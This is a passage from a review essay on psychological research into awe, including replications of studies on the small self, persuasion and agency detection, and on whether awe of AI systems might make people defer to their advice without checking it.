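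The surroundings grew in all four experiments. After the landscape film, the circle representing them grew by 0.44 standard deviations, while the figure representing the self shrank by only 0.15. So awe seems to enlarge people's sense of the world more reliably than it shrinks their sense of themselves. If the same is true of awe of AI, the accountant might come to see the system as enormous while thinking no less of her own ability.

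Awe did not lower people's sense of significance in these experiments, but Edwards et al. cite one study, by Dai and colleagues (2022), in which it did. The participants were Chinese, and the film they watched compared the Earth with much larger objects in space. Descriptions of AI that compare its training text with a lifetime's reading might likewise lower readers' sense of significance more than the northern lights would, though nobody in these studies tested that.

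Perlin and Li (2020), in *Why does awe have prosocial effects?*, object that researchers have not made clear which self awe is supposed to shrink. The usual explanation for awe's prosocial effects is that people who think less about themselves have more attention left for others. Perlin and Li propose that awe acts on several layers of the self. They compare the small self to what personality psychologists call a quiet ego. People with a quiet ego make room for others' views without putting themselves down.

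These meanings lead to different predictions about the accountant. If awe takes her mind off how she looks to her colleagues, she may ask a naive question that exposes an error. If it quiets her ego, she may find it easier to admit that she approved something by mistake. She has a reason to give way only if her competence seems small to her.

### Less weight on one's own judgement

Few studies test anything close to the claim that feeling small weakens people's trust in their own judgement. In *When a Small Self Means Manageable Obstacles*, Le, Saltsman and colleagues note that awe could make either a person's problems or their abilities seem smaller. They showed 182 students either a film of grand landscapes or one about small sea creatures. The students then gave a two-minute speech about an obstacle in their own lives, believing that the researchers would evaluate the speech.

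The researchers inferred how the students felt about the speech from their circulation, rather than by asking them. When people feel up to a task, their arteries relax and the heart pumps more blood, but when they feel it is beyond them, their arteries tighten. Awe led students who usually remember upsetting events from the outside, as an observer would, to respond as if the speech were more manageable, and led those who usually relive such events through their own eyes to respond as if it were less manageable.

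This is some evidence that awe makes certain people feel less capable. But arterial measurements reflect confidence only indirectly, and the students never had to choose between their own opinion and someone else's. Awe also didn't appear to make them care less about the task.

Status may also matter. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of awe on prosociality*, found across five studies that awe had a stronger effect on the small self among people of lower socioeconomic status. Awe at ability in particular tended to make these people feel small. That is probably the main kind of awe that AI inspires, so a trainee might be more likely than a senior partner to feel small in response to AI. The overall relationship was weak, though, with a correlation of 0.15 between people's general tendency to feel awe and the small self.

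Other findings suggest that awe doesn't reduce confidence. In the experiments by Edwards et al., awe changed neither self-esteem nor self-certainty. Piff and colleagues distinguish the small self from low self-worth, and suggest that awe doesn't lower self-esteem because its source is usually not a person, so people don't compare themselves with it. People don't feel inferior to a eucalyptus for being shorter than it, for example. But an AI system that audits accounts does the accountant's own job, so she can hardly avoid comparing herself with it, and reassuring results about trees may not apply to her.

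Humility would be better evidence, since humble people recognise the limits of their judgement. Stellar and colleagues reported in 2018 that awe increases humility, measured partly by the balance of strengths and weaknesses in people's descriptions of themselves. FORRT's *Awe and humility*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Bertrand and colleagues (2024) in a student research journal at McGill University. They found no significant difference in that balance between an awe group and a neutral group. This failed replication leaves the evidence weaker than its frequent citation suggests, but doesn't refute the original, particularly if its sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

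The meta-analysis gives no separate average for trust or compliance, though either would have helped show whether awe makes people give way. Lin and colleagues searched for studies of both, as well as of generosity, and their Chinese text uses a word for "compliance" that means obedience. But they sorted behaviour into altruism, public good and social rules, relationships, and personal traits, and mixed trust and obedience in with the rest.

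One of the surveys Lin and colleagues included measured compliance and obedience. Wang and Yu presented it, with 309 participants, at a Chinese psychology conference in 2023. Lin and colleagues classed it under relationships and recorded a correlation with awe of −0.21, the only negative correlation among 69 surveys. Taken at face value, people who were more prone to awe were less obedient, the opposite of what we would expect if awe made people more deferential. But a single conference abstract is weak evidence, and a survey can't show that awe was the cause.

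Prade and Saroglou's *Awe and social conformity* (2023), also in the meta-analysis, points the other way. It reported that awe promotes conformity to the majority opinion, and people who conform give their own view less weight. But the participants gave that weight to a majority that had not inspired the awe.

### Where the weight goes

The generosity experiments have the same limitation. Mountains and trees made students feel small, but the students gave raffle entries to strangers and pens to an experimenter. These experiments therefore can't show whether people yield to the thing that makes them feel small.

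Research on the environment comes a little closer. In the experiments that Lin and colleagues pooled, awe's effect on helping was 1.12 when the help was for the environment, as when people said they would donate to a conservation group, compared with 0.44 when it was for an individual and 0.47 when it was for a group. Most of the experiments used physical things such as landscapes to inspire awe, so in many cases the help for the environment probably went to something like the source of the awe.

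That might mean that awe directs goodwill towards its source. But a film of a magnificent forest might also remind people that forests are worth saving, which would be a good reason to donate regardless of what they felt. Wanting to protect something is also different from accepting its judgement. By analogy, someone in awe of an AI system might object to its developer shutting it down and still check all its calculations.

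A simple model shows what a proper test would need. Suppose an insurance adjuster estimates fire damage at $4,000, her colleague says $5,000 and an AI system says $6,000. If their errors are independent and none of them tends to guess too high or too low, she gets the most accurate combined estimate by giving each source a weight of

weight = (1/σ²) / (the sum of 1/σ² over all the sources)

where σ is the typical size of that source's errors. The table shows what happens when she changes her mind about those errors.

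| What the adjuster believes | Her own weight | Colleague's weight | AI's weight | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are equally reliable | 33% | 33% | 33% | $5,000 |
| Her own errors are twice as large as she thought | 11% | 44% | 44% | $5,333 |
| Her errors are twice as large, and the AI's half as large | 5% | 19% | 76% | $5,714 |

In the second row, she has lost confidence in herself, and the weight she gives the AI has risen from 33% to 44%. The weight she gives her colleague has risen by as much, so she isn't deferring to the AI in particular. She does that only in the third row, where part of the weight she moves to the AI comes from her colleague.

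If the colleague were absent, the same loss of confidence would raise the AI's weight from 50% to 80%. Researchers could therefore mistake ordinary self-doubt for deference to the source of awe in a study where the AI was the only adviser. To tell them apart, they would have to inspire awe of the AI system itself, offer participants advice from both the system and a person, and see whether the weight given to the system's advice rose more than the weight given to the person's. None of the studies of generosity did this. Research on thoughts of God and the acceptance of AI comes closer, but it did not begin by inspiring awe of the AI.

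In the model, giving the AI more weight is also not always a mistake. If the adjuster's errors are twice as large as she thought, she should change her estimate. Awe would do harm by changing her beliefs about the errors when the errors had not changed.

### Humility as a reason to check

Doubting one's own judgement can also make a person more careful. A nurse who knows she sometimes misplaces a decimal point is more likely to ask a colleague to recalculate a dose than one who is sure of her arithmetic. If awe makes people more aware that they can be wrong, it could lead them to use checklists, ask for second opinions and support independent testing of AI.

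The accountant's belief that the AI system is reliable is also one of her judgements. If awe makes her doubt her judgement in general, it should make her doubt this belief too, which gives her less reason to accept the system's answer unchecked. The argument for deference holds only if awe weakens her confidence in her reading of the accounts but not her confidence in the system.

A defender of that argument can reply that the auditor may not need to rely on her own judgement to trust the system, because it may have a published record of catching errors that auditors miss. Awe might also raise her opinion of the system directly, without any reasoning about her own reliability. Both replies are plausible, but the first depends on evidence about the system and the second on admiration for it, rather than on feeling small.

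Lower entitlement could also make people either more deferential or more cautious. The students who looked up at the eucalyptus trees felt less entitled than the others. An employee who feels this way might think she has no right to hold up a project by questioning the AI's figures, or she might stop thinking of routine checks as beneath her.

Whether feeling small makes people more cautious or more deferential may depend on what help is available. An accountant who doubts herself can ask an experienced colleague at the next desk. If she is working alone at midnight on a deadline, the AI system is her only source of a second opinion. A citizen who doubts her ability to assess AI can support independent testing without doing any of it herself.

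## Awe and the scrutiny of weak arguments

Self-doubt protects people from bad advice only if it leads them to examine the evidence, and there is an argument that awe has this effect. Awe makes people aware of gaps in their understanding of the world, which they need information to fill. They therefore pay closer attention to the information in front of them and rely less on rules of thumb, including the rule that experts are usually right. If so, people in awe should notice sooner than others when an expert has argued badly. A loan officer in awe of an AI system would read its reasons for refusing an applicant and object if they were poor.

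Psychologists call it systematic processing when people judge a message by the quality of its arguments, and heuristic processing when they rely on cues such as the author's rank or the number of arguments. People in good moods usually rely more on cues. In a typical experiment, sad people accept a proposal backed by strong arguments and reject it when the arguments are weak, while happy people find both versions fairly persuasive.

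Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010), in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing*, predicted that awe would make people more careful, although one might expect awe, as a mostly pleasant emotion, to make them careless. Their theory was that awe evolved to help people learn from unfamiliar surroundings.

### Nine arguments for an exam

In their first experiment, 398 students at a large public university spent up to 12 minutes writing about a memory. The awe group wrote about seeing a panoramic view for the first time, and the neutral group wrote about the last time they did the laundry. Five other groups recalled events that bring on other pleasant emotions, such as hearing a funny joke or eating a delicious meal.

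The students then read what they took to be an unrelated report on a plan to make every senior pass a comprehensive exam. Its nine arguments for the plan were either all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that starting salaries at the University of Virginia had risen by over $6,000 in the two years after it introduced such exams, compared with $850 at similar universities. In the weak version, a professor's son had surveyed his friends there, and over 55% of them liked the idea.

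Emotion made no significant difference to how persuasive the strong arguments were. It did affect the weak ones:

| Emotion | Weak arguments, compared with the neutral group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | More persuasive | 0.018 |
| Anticipatory enthusiasm | More persuasive | 0.055 |
| Love for someone who cares for you | More persuasive | 0.062 |
| Contentment | More persuasive | 0.23 |
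| Awe | Less persuasive | 0.034 |
| Love for someone you care for | Less persuasive | 0.032 |

A good mood can't explain the awe result. When Griskevicius and colleagues tested the writing tasks on a separate group, recalling a view left people happier than recalling something funny did (5.11 versus 4.20 on a 0-to-6 scale).

Awe accounted for about 1.2% of the variation in students' attitudes (eta squared = 0.012). This figure understates the effect because the calculation includes the variation within all 14 groups, while only about 80 students were in the two groups that matter here. The reported statistics imply that those two groups differed by roughly half a standard deviation.

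Awed students became harder to persuade only when the arguments were weak. In signal detection terms, this looks more like greater sensitivity to argument quality than a general readiness to say no. However, Griskevicius and colleagues compared strong with weak arguments within each group, and did not test whether the difference was larger in the awe group than in the neutral group.

### An essay by a Harvard professor

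The second experiment added an authority. The 337 students read a short story and tried to feel what its main character felt. In the awe story, the character visits Paris for the first time and looks out over the city from the top of the Eiffel Tower. In the neutral story, the character does the laundry.

The students then read an essay arguing that universities should grade more harshly, so that the average grade would be a C. The researchers had deliberately given it weak arguments, such as that students would feel better about themselves. But they attributed the essay to a distinguished professor of education at Harvard and laid it out as if it came from the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. A student who deferred to the professor would have approved of the plan.

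Awed students liked it less than the neutral group did (r = 0.18, p = 0.036). The gap was about 0.56 points on a nine-point scale, or just under 0.4 standard deviations. This is the closest that research on awe and persuasion comes to showing that awe reduces deference.

The experiment had no strong version of this essay, so its results can't separate careful reading from dislike of the plan. Griskevicius and colleagues left it out because emotion had not affected responses to strong arguments in the first experiment, but that experiment was about a different proposal.

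The researchers' own data suggest another explanation. Awed students felt less responsible for the situation in the story than neutral students did, and students who felt less responsible tended to like harsher grading less. Perhaps a trip up the Eiffel Tower puts people in a holiday mood, which makes stricter grading less appealing. The test for this explanation was not significant (p = 0.188), but neither was the test for the researchers' preferred explanation.

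### What the awed readers were thinking

If awe works by making people read critically, awed students should have had more critical thoughts. After rating the proposal, the students listed what had gone through their minds as they read, and marked each thought as favourable, unfavourable or irrelevant. These are the averages:

| Thoughts | Neutral | Awe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 2.00 | 2.98 | +0.98 |
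| Unfavourable | 1.94 | 2.23 | +0.29 |
| Irrelevant | 1.18 | 1.96 | +0.78 |
| Total | 5.12 | 7.17 | +2.05 |

Awed students listed more thoughts, but nearly half of the extra thoughts favoured the proposal and only about one in seven opposed it. Their overall lean towards favourable thoughts was not significantly greater than the neutral group's. Even so, the result fits the theory poorly, because the awed students listed more favourable thoughts and still rated the essay lower. The number of thoughts a student listed also didn't predict how persuasive that student found the essay.

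Griskevicius and colleagues had also expected doubt to explain the effect. Awed students reported slightly less certainty than neutral students (5.77 compared with 6.33 on a nine-point scale), but this difference did not significantly account for their lower ratings (p = 0.215). Students rated their certainty about the outcome of the situation in the story, such as the visit to the tower. The argument for caution depends on whether they doubted their own knowledge, which this question did not measure.

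The experiments give some evidence that awe makes weak arguments less persuasive, but hardly any about why. Whether the effect extends to AI may depend on the reason. If awe works by making people doubt what they know, awe of an AI system might have the same effect. But if the effect comes from feeling carefree while imagining a holiday, there is little reason to expect a claims handler to read more critically at work because her software amazes her.

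### How solid the finding is

Neither experiment appears to have a published direct replication. FORRT's *Emotion*, a list of replications of work from the journal that published both experiments, covers only ten studies and does not include this one.

Both p-values for awe were close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the true effects are as large as the measured ones, a new experiment of the same size would give a significant result only a little over half the time. Graziosi and colleagues mostly failed to reproduce other effects of awe, so the true effects may well be smaller.

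Researchers treat a wide gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments as a sign of careful thought, partly because an older study found a wider gap among people who enjoy thinking. In 2016 the Many Labs 3 project repeated that study with 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, strong arguments were again more persuasive than weak ones, but the gap was not reliably wider among people who enjoy thinking. The gap may therefore be a poorer measure of careful thought than researchers have assumed.

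In a later conference poster, *Persuasion Processing*, Parmley, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that weak arguments swayed people who felt serene more than people who felt awe. That fits the original result, but it could equally mean that serenity makes people gullible and awe has no effect. In *The influence of emotions on information processing and persuasion*, Stavraki, Lamprinakos and colleagues (2020) found that awe's effects on persuasion depend on which aspect of the emotion the researchers highlight. If so, awe may make people careful in some circumstances but not in others.

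### Remembering a dinner

Checking an AI system's work often means noticing that a document doesn't say what one expected. People are bad at this because they fill gaps with what usually happens. Someone who hears a story about a restaurant may later "remember" that the waiter poured the wine, though the story never mentioned it.

Danvers and Shiota (2017), in *Going off script*, tested whether awe reduces false memories of typical details. In three studies, a video or guided imagery put participants in an emotional state. They then heard a story about a romantic dinner and answered true-or-false questions about it. Awe consistently reduced these false memories. It was less clear that awe helped people remember unexpected details, such as whether the waiter wore glasses. Ihm (2021), in *Awe and Accommodation*, notes that awe significantly improved memory for unexpected details in only one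 of the three studies.

Ihm ran a similar test with pictures. Eighty-three students recalled a moment of awe or amusement, looked at photographs of kitchens, bathrooms and other rooms for two seconds each, and then said which objects they had seen. On average, the awe group wrongly recognised 6.2 of the 24 objects that had not been in the photographs, and the amusement group 8.5. Both groups recognised about eight of the 12 out-of-place objects that had been there, such as a pepper grinder in a bathroom.

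Ihm also calculated sensitivity and bias. Awed students were somewhat better at telling real objects from absent ones and somewhat readier to say that an object had not been there, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.088 and p = 0.099). The study had no neutral group, so amusement may have made people worse rather than awe making them better.

These results support a narrower claim than the argument for caution requires, because nobody in these studies had to disagree with anyone. Awed people may be less likely to see what they expect to see, which would help a proofreader notice that an AI system had dropped the word "not" from a contract.

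Awe also may not be enough to break a habit. In another of Ihm's experiments, 155 students learned a roundabout way to measure out water with three jars, recalled a moment of awe or amusement, and then got three problems that also had a shorter solution. The awe group used the old method on 0.44 of the three problems on average and the amusement group on 0.49, not a significant difference. Students who reported more awe did drop the old method more often, but the amount of awe they felt within each group wasn't randomly assigned, so something else may explain the link. An operator who has spent a year approving AI decisions without reading them has a much stronger habit than those students did.

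### People who often feel awe

Another way to test the argument is to ask whether people who often feel awe reason more carefully. Gottlieb, Keltner and Lombrozo (2018), in *Awe as a Scientific Emotion*, report six online studies of people in the United States. Participants rated statements such as "I feel wonder almost every day" and answered questions about science or the natural world. Gottlieb and colleagues controlled for six other positive emotions, belief in God and education.

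In the first three studies, with about 300 people each, awe-prone people better understood how science works, for instance that scientists keep testing and revising their theories (coefficients of 0.35, 0.18 and 0.20). In a fourth study of 470 people, awe-prone people were less likely to believe that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years (−0.12). In a fifth, with 608 people, the link between proneness to awe and preferring evolution to creationism was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). In the sixth, 2,035 people had 5.5 seconds to judge each of a long series of explanations, including false ones such as that lightning releases electricity "in order to travel". Awe-prone people rejected slightly more of the false ones (0.10).

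Awe-prone people were no more likely to believe that science is the only reliable path to knowledge. This is mild evidence of caution rather than deference, since it suggests that they respect the testing of claims without treating science as infallible.

The evidence is still weak. Gottlieb and colleagues stress that these are associations, and that understanding science may lead people to feel awe more often. The awe questionnaire also includes "I seek out experiences that challenge my understanding of the world", which describes curiosity at least as well as awe. In the second study, the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for need for closure, a dislike of ambiguity. People who tolerate ambiguity may simply be more prone to awe and better at science.

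Holding other emotions constant also makes a large difference. Joy had a coefficient of −0.49 in the first study, so someone equally far above average in awe and joy would be predicted to understand science slightly less well than average. This combination is common because people prone to one positive emotion tend to be prone to the others.

Being prone to awe may also differ from feeling it at a given moment. Gottlieb and colleagues cite experiments in which inducing awe made people less tolerant of uncertainty and less inclined to accept evolution, while awe-prone people tend to be more tolerant of uncertainty. A study of awe-prone people is therefore weak evidence of how an astonishing AI demonstration affects its audience.

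### When the adviser inspires the awe

These experiments differ from AI mainly in that the awe was incidental. The Eiffel Tower had nothing to do with the Harvard professor, so awe gave students no new reason to believe the professor. When an AI system inspires awe and then gives advice, people are in awe of the adviser itself, which may give them a reason to believe the advice.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a reader rates an essay by the formula

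rating = w × Q + (1 − w) × A

where Q is the quality of its arguments out of 10, A is the author's apparent authority out of 10, and w is the weight the reader gives to the arguments. A weak essay by a professor might have Q = 2 and A = 8. A reader who weighs the two equally gives it 5.0. If a view of Paris raises w to 0.6, the rating drops to 4.4.

If the author is an AI system with the same starting authority, awe of the system raises w to 0.6 as before, but it also raises A from 8 to 9.5. The rating is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 5.0, so the extra scrutiny and the extra authority cancel out. If awe had raised w only to 0.55, the rating would have risen to about 5.4, and the awed reader would have been more deferential than a calm one despite reading more carefully. These numbers are invented. The experiments on persuasion measured only awe's effect on scrutiny, not its effect on the author's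 authority.

Awe can still sway people who think carefully. In a review of how emotion affects persuasion, Petty and Briñol (2015) explain that people who are thinking hard can treat an emotion as an argument if it seems relevant to the merits of the proposal. Awe at a tower is irrelevant to grading policy, but awe at an AI system's abilities does seem relevant to whether its advice is good, so a careful reader might count it in the system's favour.

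Awe may also distort how people remember what inspired it. In *Beyond Arousal*, a conference poster on two studies with 258 participants in total, Katz and Shiota (2025) report a "positive vibrancy bias" in memory for awe-inspiring images. This apparently means that people remembered the images as more vivid than they were. If people remember an AI system's performance in the same flattering way, they will overestimate its record, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

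Wanting to learn could also lead to deference. In *Inspired to Create*, Rudd, Hildebrand and Vohs found across eight experiments that awe makes people more eager to make things themselves. In six of them, mediation analysis suggested that awe did this by making people more open to learning. In the first experiment, which did not test that explanation, 165 people watched a television commercial and then chose between a recipe for Valentine's chocolates and a discount on ready-made ones. After an awe-inspiring commercial, 53.6% chose the recipe, compared with 29.8% after a cheerful one.

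The effect depended on need for closure, and the researchers had predicted that it would be stronger in people who dislike ambiguity. They note that when such people feel uncertain, they search for more information and consider more alternatives, but also accept persuasive messages more readily. They might therefore read widely in a library but stop searching after a chatbot's first answer, because it arrives in seconds.

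Even if awe sharpens scrutiny, it may not help with the errors that matter most. In the first experiment by Griskevicius and colleagues, awe did not change how persuasive students found strong arguments, and one of those was strong because it cited a precise salary figure that students had no way to check. A language model can support a wrong answer with equally precise figures. An awed operator who judges the argument by how good it looks will accept it, and would find the mistake only by looking up the figures. Some systems give a recommendation with no argument, so the operator can judge only the system's reputation.

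It also matters whether people feel awe before or after they think. In the persuasion experiments, people felt awe before they read the essay, but many operators form their own view before they see the AI system's answer. Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2018), in *Affective and cognitive validation of thoughts*, studied emotions that people feel after they have finished thinking. Awe is both pleasant and linked to doubt. When the researchers drew attention to how confident or doubtful an emotion felt, people relied on their earlier thoughts less after awe or surprise than after anger or disgust. When they drew attention to how pleasant it felt, the pattern reversed.

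Suppose a tax inspector spots a suspicious deduction, and then the AI system clears the return with an analysis of the company's accounts that awes her. If she mainly notices the doubt that comes with awe, she may drop a correct objection, even though awe earlier in the day might have helped her find the deduction. But the experiments compared awe with anger and disgust, so they don't show whether an awed inspector would trust her own notes less than a calm one would.

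## Awe and the belief that a mind is at work

A well-known set of experiments reported that awed people believe more strongly in supernatural powers and more often think that a person wrote a random string of digits. Psychologists call this agency detection, the tendency to see an intentional agent behind events. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that awe makes people harder to fool with a weak argument. Agency detection could matter for AI, because someone who sees a mind behind a system's answers may treat them as advice from somebody who knows best.

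### Five studies with films

Most of the studies in *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* (Valdesolo and Graham, 2014) used three films: landscapes from the BBC's *Planet Earth*, animals behaving comically, and an old television interview. In three of the studies, participants then answered questions about the supernatural, such as how far a god or some other nonhuman force controls events. In the other two, they judged whether a person or a computer had produced strings of numbers, all of which came from a random-number generator (Patheos, *Awe increases religious belief*).

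| Study | People | Films | What increased after the awe film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Landscapes, funny animals, interview | Belief in supernatural control |
| 2 | 81 | The same three | Belief in supernatural control |
| 3 | 120 | The same three | Seeing human work in number strings |
| 4 | 76 | Landscapes, interview | Seeing human work in number strings |
| 5 | 112 | Two commercials, one awe-inspiring and one cheerful | Supernatural belief |

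Valdesolo and Graham propose that awe makes uncertainty harder to bear. In their account, people who encounter something they can't make sense of dislike the feeling and look for an explanation that will end it. Concluding that someone meant the event to happen relieves the discomfort, but attributing it to chance does not. Mediation analyses in Studies 2 and 4 supported this path, although the researchers did not randomly assign intolerance of uncertainty.

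The samples were also small. With 76 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.46 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, only about one in four studies of that size would find a significant difference, and those studies would overestimate the effect.

### Which explanation people reach for

The Association for Psychological Science's *Experiencing Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural* reports that the researchers suggest awe motivates people to look for explanations of any kind, including scientific ones. Belief in God might therefore be only one way to meet the need for an explanation.

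Valdesolo describes three later experiments on this idea in *How Awe Shapes Views of Science* (Scientific American). Participants said how religious they were, watched an awe-inspiring, amusing or neutral video, then gave their views on science. In the first two experiments, awe made religious people agree less with statements like the claim that science can entirely explain the events of this world. It did not change the views of people who weren't religious.

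The third experiment offered participants two accounts of evolution, one describing it as random and unstructured and the other as following certain paths. Awe made nonreligious people more likely to prefer the orderly account. Religious people tended to prefer the orderly account regardless of what they had watched.

Awe affected only believers in the first two experiments and only nonbelievers in the third. Together, these results suggest that awe pushes people towards whatever kind of order they already find believable. But with two groups and several ways to measure attitudes to science, a researcher has more chances to find a significant result somewhere, and a theory that allows either group to respond is hard to refute.

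If this reading is right, two people in awe of the same AI system could explain its behavior very differently. A software engineer might attribute a startling answer to the training data, while her father might decide that the machine has a mind and understands him.

### What happened when others repeated the studies

Graziosi and colleagues tried four times to reproduce these effects. They found no effect of awe on supernatural belief, judgements of number strings or tolerance of uncertainty in either the film experiment with 625 people or a writing experiment with 570. In a third experiment, 91 students wore virtual-reality headsets, and some of them experienced a simulated ascent from the building they were in until they could see the whole Earth. Those students felt awe, but it had no significant effect on their beliefs or their judgements of the number strings.

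In the film experiment, the awe group scored 5.39 on the number strings and the interview group scored 5.54, a slight difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The experiment was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about 0.1 standard deviations, at least for that film and those participants. A defender of the predicted effect could object that participants filled in a long set of questionnaires in a fixed order, and that the awe may have worn off before they finished.

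The fourth attempt answers that objection. It repeated Valdesolo and Graham's first study with the original films and questions and 300 people, two and a half times the original number. These are the averages:

| Film | Awe | Belief in supernatural control | Belief in God |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 5.56 | 4.75 | 5.36 |
| Funny animals | 3.00 | 4.39 | 4.68 |
| Interview | 4.27 | 3.99 | 4.64 |

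Neither belief differed significantly across the three groups, but in a pairwise comparison, the landscape group believed more in supernatural control than the interview group did, by about 0.3 standard deviations (p = 0.028).

I doubt that awe explains even this difference. The interview inspired more awe than the funny animals did, yet its viewers believed least in supernatural control. Belief was higher after the two films about nature, and footage of nature may remind people of a creator whether or not it awes them. But in the original research, the effect also appeared after a film of impossible scenes, such as a huge waterfall running through city streets, which is evidence against this explanation. The gap between the animal and interview groups is also small enough to be due to chance.

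Valdesolo has since co-authored a preregistered repeat of the same study, conducted in person on a campus, with laboratory staff and about 300 participants. Graziosi and colleagues report that the films again produced awe but no difference in belief, even between the landscape and interview groups, so the in-person setting evidently didn't restore the effect.

Perhaps the awe was too weak. The film people saw accounted for 47% of the variation in awe in the original study and 30% in the online repeat. Graziosi and colleagues suggest that short films may give only "micro" doses, and found that people who reported more awe tended to score higher on several outcomes. That result may reflect temperament, since people who feel more awe at a film may have been more religious before they watched it. If stronger awe is necessary, a chatbot on a laptop would probably not inspire enough in most people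 either.

### Threat, control and the detection of agents

A weak finding is easier to believe if a well-supported theory predicts it. Two theories could predict this one, but problems have emerged with both.

Compensatory control theory holds that people who feel they have little control over their lives lean on a belief in some outside power that keeps order, such as a god or a government. If AI makes users feel powerless, they might therefore welcome an AI system that takes charge, which would be thorough deference. In the experiment that made the theory famous, which had only nine people in each group, people believed more in a controlling God if the researchers had undermined their sense of control.

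*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original research with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The team included Aaron Kay, who had led the original research. They found moderate to strong evidence that threatening people's sense of control has no effect on belief in a controlling God. Americans who generally felt less in control believed in such a God more, but the Dutch showed no such pattern.

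Before running the experiment, Hoogeveen and colleagues had pooled the original study and seven later tests. The pooled effect was 0.60 standard deviations, about as large as the average effect of awe on generosity, but most of the samples had fewer than 50 people. A large average effect across many small studies doesn't guarantee that a large study will find the same effect.

The theory's wider claim, that people who lack control look for many kinds of structure, has stronger support. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 55 studies that found an effect of 0.49, and a reanalysis that reduced it to 0.38 after allowing for unpublished work. One such structure is a nonrandom version of evolution, much like the one nonbelievers preferred when they felt awe. So people who feel uncertain may still look for order without looking for someone responsible for it.

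According to the other theory, evolution gave humans a "hyperactive agency detection device". Someone who hears a branch snap in a dark forest loses little by imagining a predator but may die if she fails to notice a real one. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who tended to see agents that weren't there, especially when they were afraid. This theory applies most directly to threat-based awe, whereas the films that Valdesolo and Graham used were mostly pleasant.

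In *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) report six experiments with 233 people. They frightened participants with pictures, horror-film music or a dark virtual basement, and asked them to detect a walking figure among moving dots, a voice in noise, or intention in the movement of shapes. Fear did not increase false detections. In the figure and voice tasks, people leaned towards saying nobody was there.

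But horror music gives a listener no reason to expect a figure among dots. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, fixed this by making the agents the threat. They sent people into a foggy virtual forest for five minutes and told them to press a button whenever they noticed one of the beings said to live there, though the forest was empty. People who had heard that the beings were hostile pressed an average of 4.89 times, compared with 3.08 for those who had heard that they were neutral.

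This gap was not quite significant among the 199 people analysed (p = 0.060) because individuals varied so much, with one pressing 61 times. A further test could not rule out a meaningful effect, so the experiment does not settle the question. More anxious participants reported more beings, but seeing more beings may have made them anxious.

People's expectations seem to matter more. In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) told 74 people that either 75% or 25% of a series of dot displays contained a human walker, when the real figure was 50%. Those who expected more walkers were readier to say they saw one, and the gap was widest when the display was hardest to read. Across both groups, people became less willing to report a walker as the displays got noisier, whereas a hair-trigger detector should have made them more willing. The effect of expectations disappeared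 among the 26 people who guessed early what the experiment was about.

Belief in the supernatural may not come from seeing too many agents either. *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* describes an experiment at a paranormal fair in which people sorted blurry images into faces and houses. Believers in the paranormal showed no bias towards faces, but sceptics were biased and more often mistook a face for a house.

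### Scrutiny and credulity together

Awe seems to make people more likely to reject a professor's weak essay, but also more likely to see a person behind random numbers. Both results may arise because awe makes people want an explanation, and they take whichever one is at hand. The professor's essay was about grading and didn't explain the view from the Eiffel Tower, so awed students had no special reason to accept it. Valdesolo's later experiments also fit this account.

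The availability explanation fits the number-string results less well. Participants had two explanations to consider, a person and a computer, and both were equally available. To explain why awe would favour the person, we have to add that people prefer explanations that involve a purpose, and availability then explains little of the result.

An untested prediction about AI also follows from the account. A person in awe of a system's answer should be more likely to accept a bad explanation of how the system produced it than a bad argument about something else. For example, she might believe a salesman's claim that the software "thinks like a doctor" but still notice the flaws in its advice about her pension.

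Another possibility is that the experiments measured different abilities. An experiment with both strong and weak arguments can measure how well people tell good reasons from bad ones. The number task had no human-made strings, so it measured only false alarms. Suppose Ann and Ben each see ten random strings, and Ann attributes six to a human while Ben attributes four. Ann looks more credulous. But if they also saw ten strings that people had made up, and Ann recognised nine while Ben recognised five, Ann would be much better at telling human strings from random ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.03 to Ben's 0.25, even though she is more inclined to see a human.

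Awe could therefore make people both more sensitive to bad arguments and more inclined to believe that a mind is at work. An operator who feels awe might notice a false step in an AI system's reasoning and still be convinced that the system had a motive for taking it.

Both lines of research assume that awe makes people feel uncertain. Griskevicius and colleagues expected this to make people think harder, and Valdesolo and Graham expected it to make them look for order. But in Graziosi and colleagues' film experiment, the awe group scored 3.88 on tolerance of uncertainty and the interview group scored 3.84. The writing experiment found no significant difference either. If short films and written memories don't make people less comfortable with uncertainty, both explanations fail at their first step.

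The simplest explanation is that one of the findings is wrong, more likely the one on agency detection. Researchers have tried several times to reproduce it with larger samples and have mostly failed, once with an original author on the team. The scrutiny finding has survived partly because nobody seems to have repeated those experiments directly, so I would not assume it is correct.

### Seeing a mind in an AI system

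In the argument that agency detection leads to deference, someone in awe of an AI system comes to see a mind in it. She thinks this mind is more capable than her own and means her well, so she accepts what it tells her without checking.

The evidence for the first step is poor. Graziosi and colleagues asked participants in their film experiment how much of a mind they saw in eight things: an adult, a baby, a dead woman, a dog, God, a robot, Superman and a tree. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average was 2.76 after the landscapes and 2.67 after the interview, which was not a significant difference. But this average is not a sensitive measure of beliefs about AI, because the robot was only one of the eight things. If awe had raised the robot's score by half a point and left the others alone, the average would have risen by only 0.06. The researchers also collected these answers in 2018 or soon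 after, when few people had talked with a machine that could hold a conversation.

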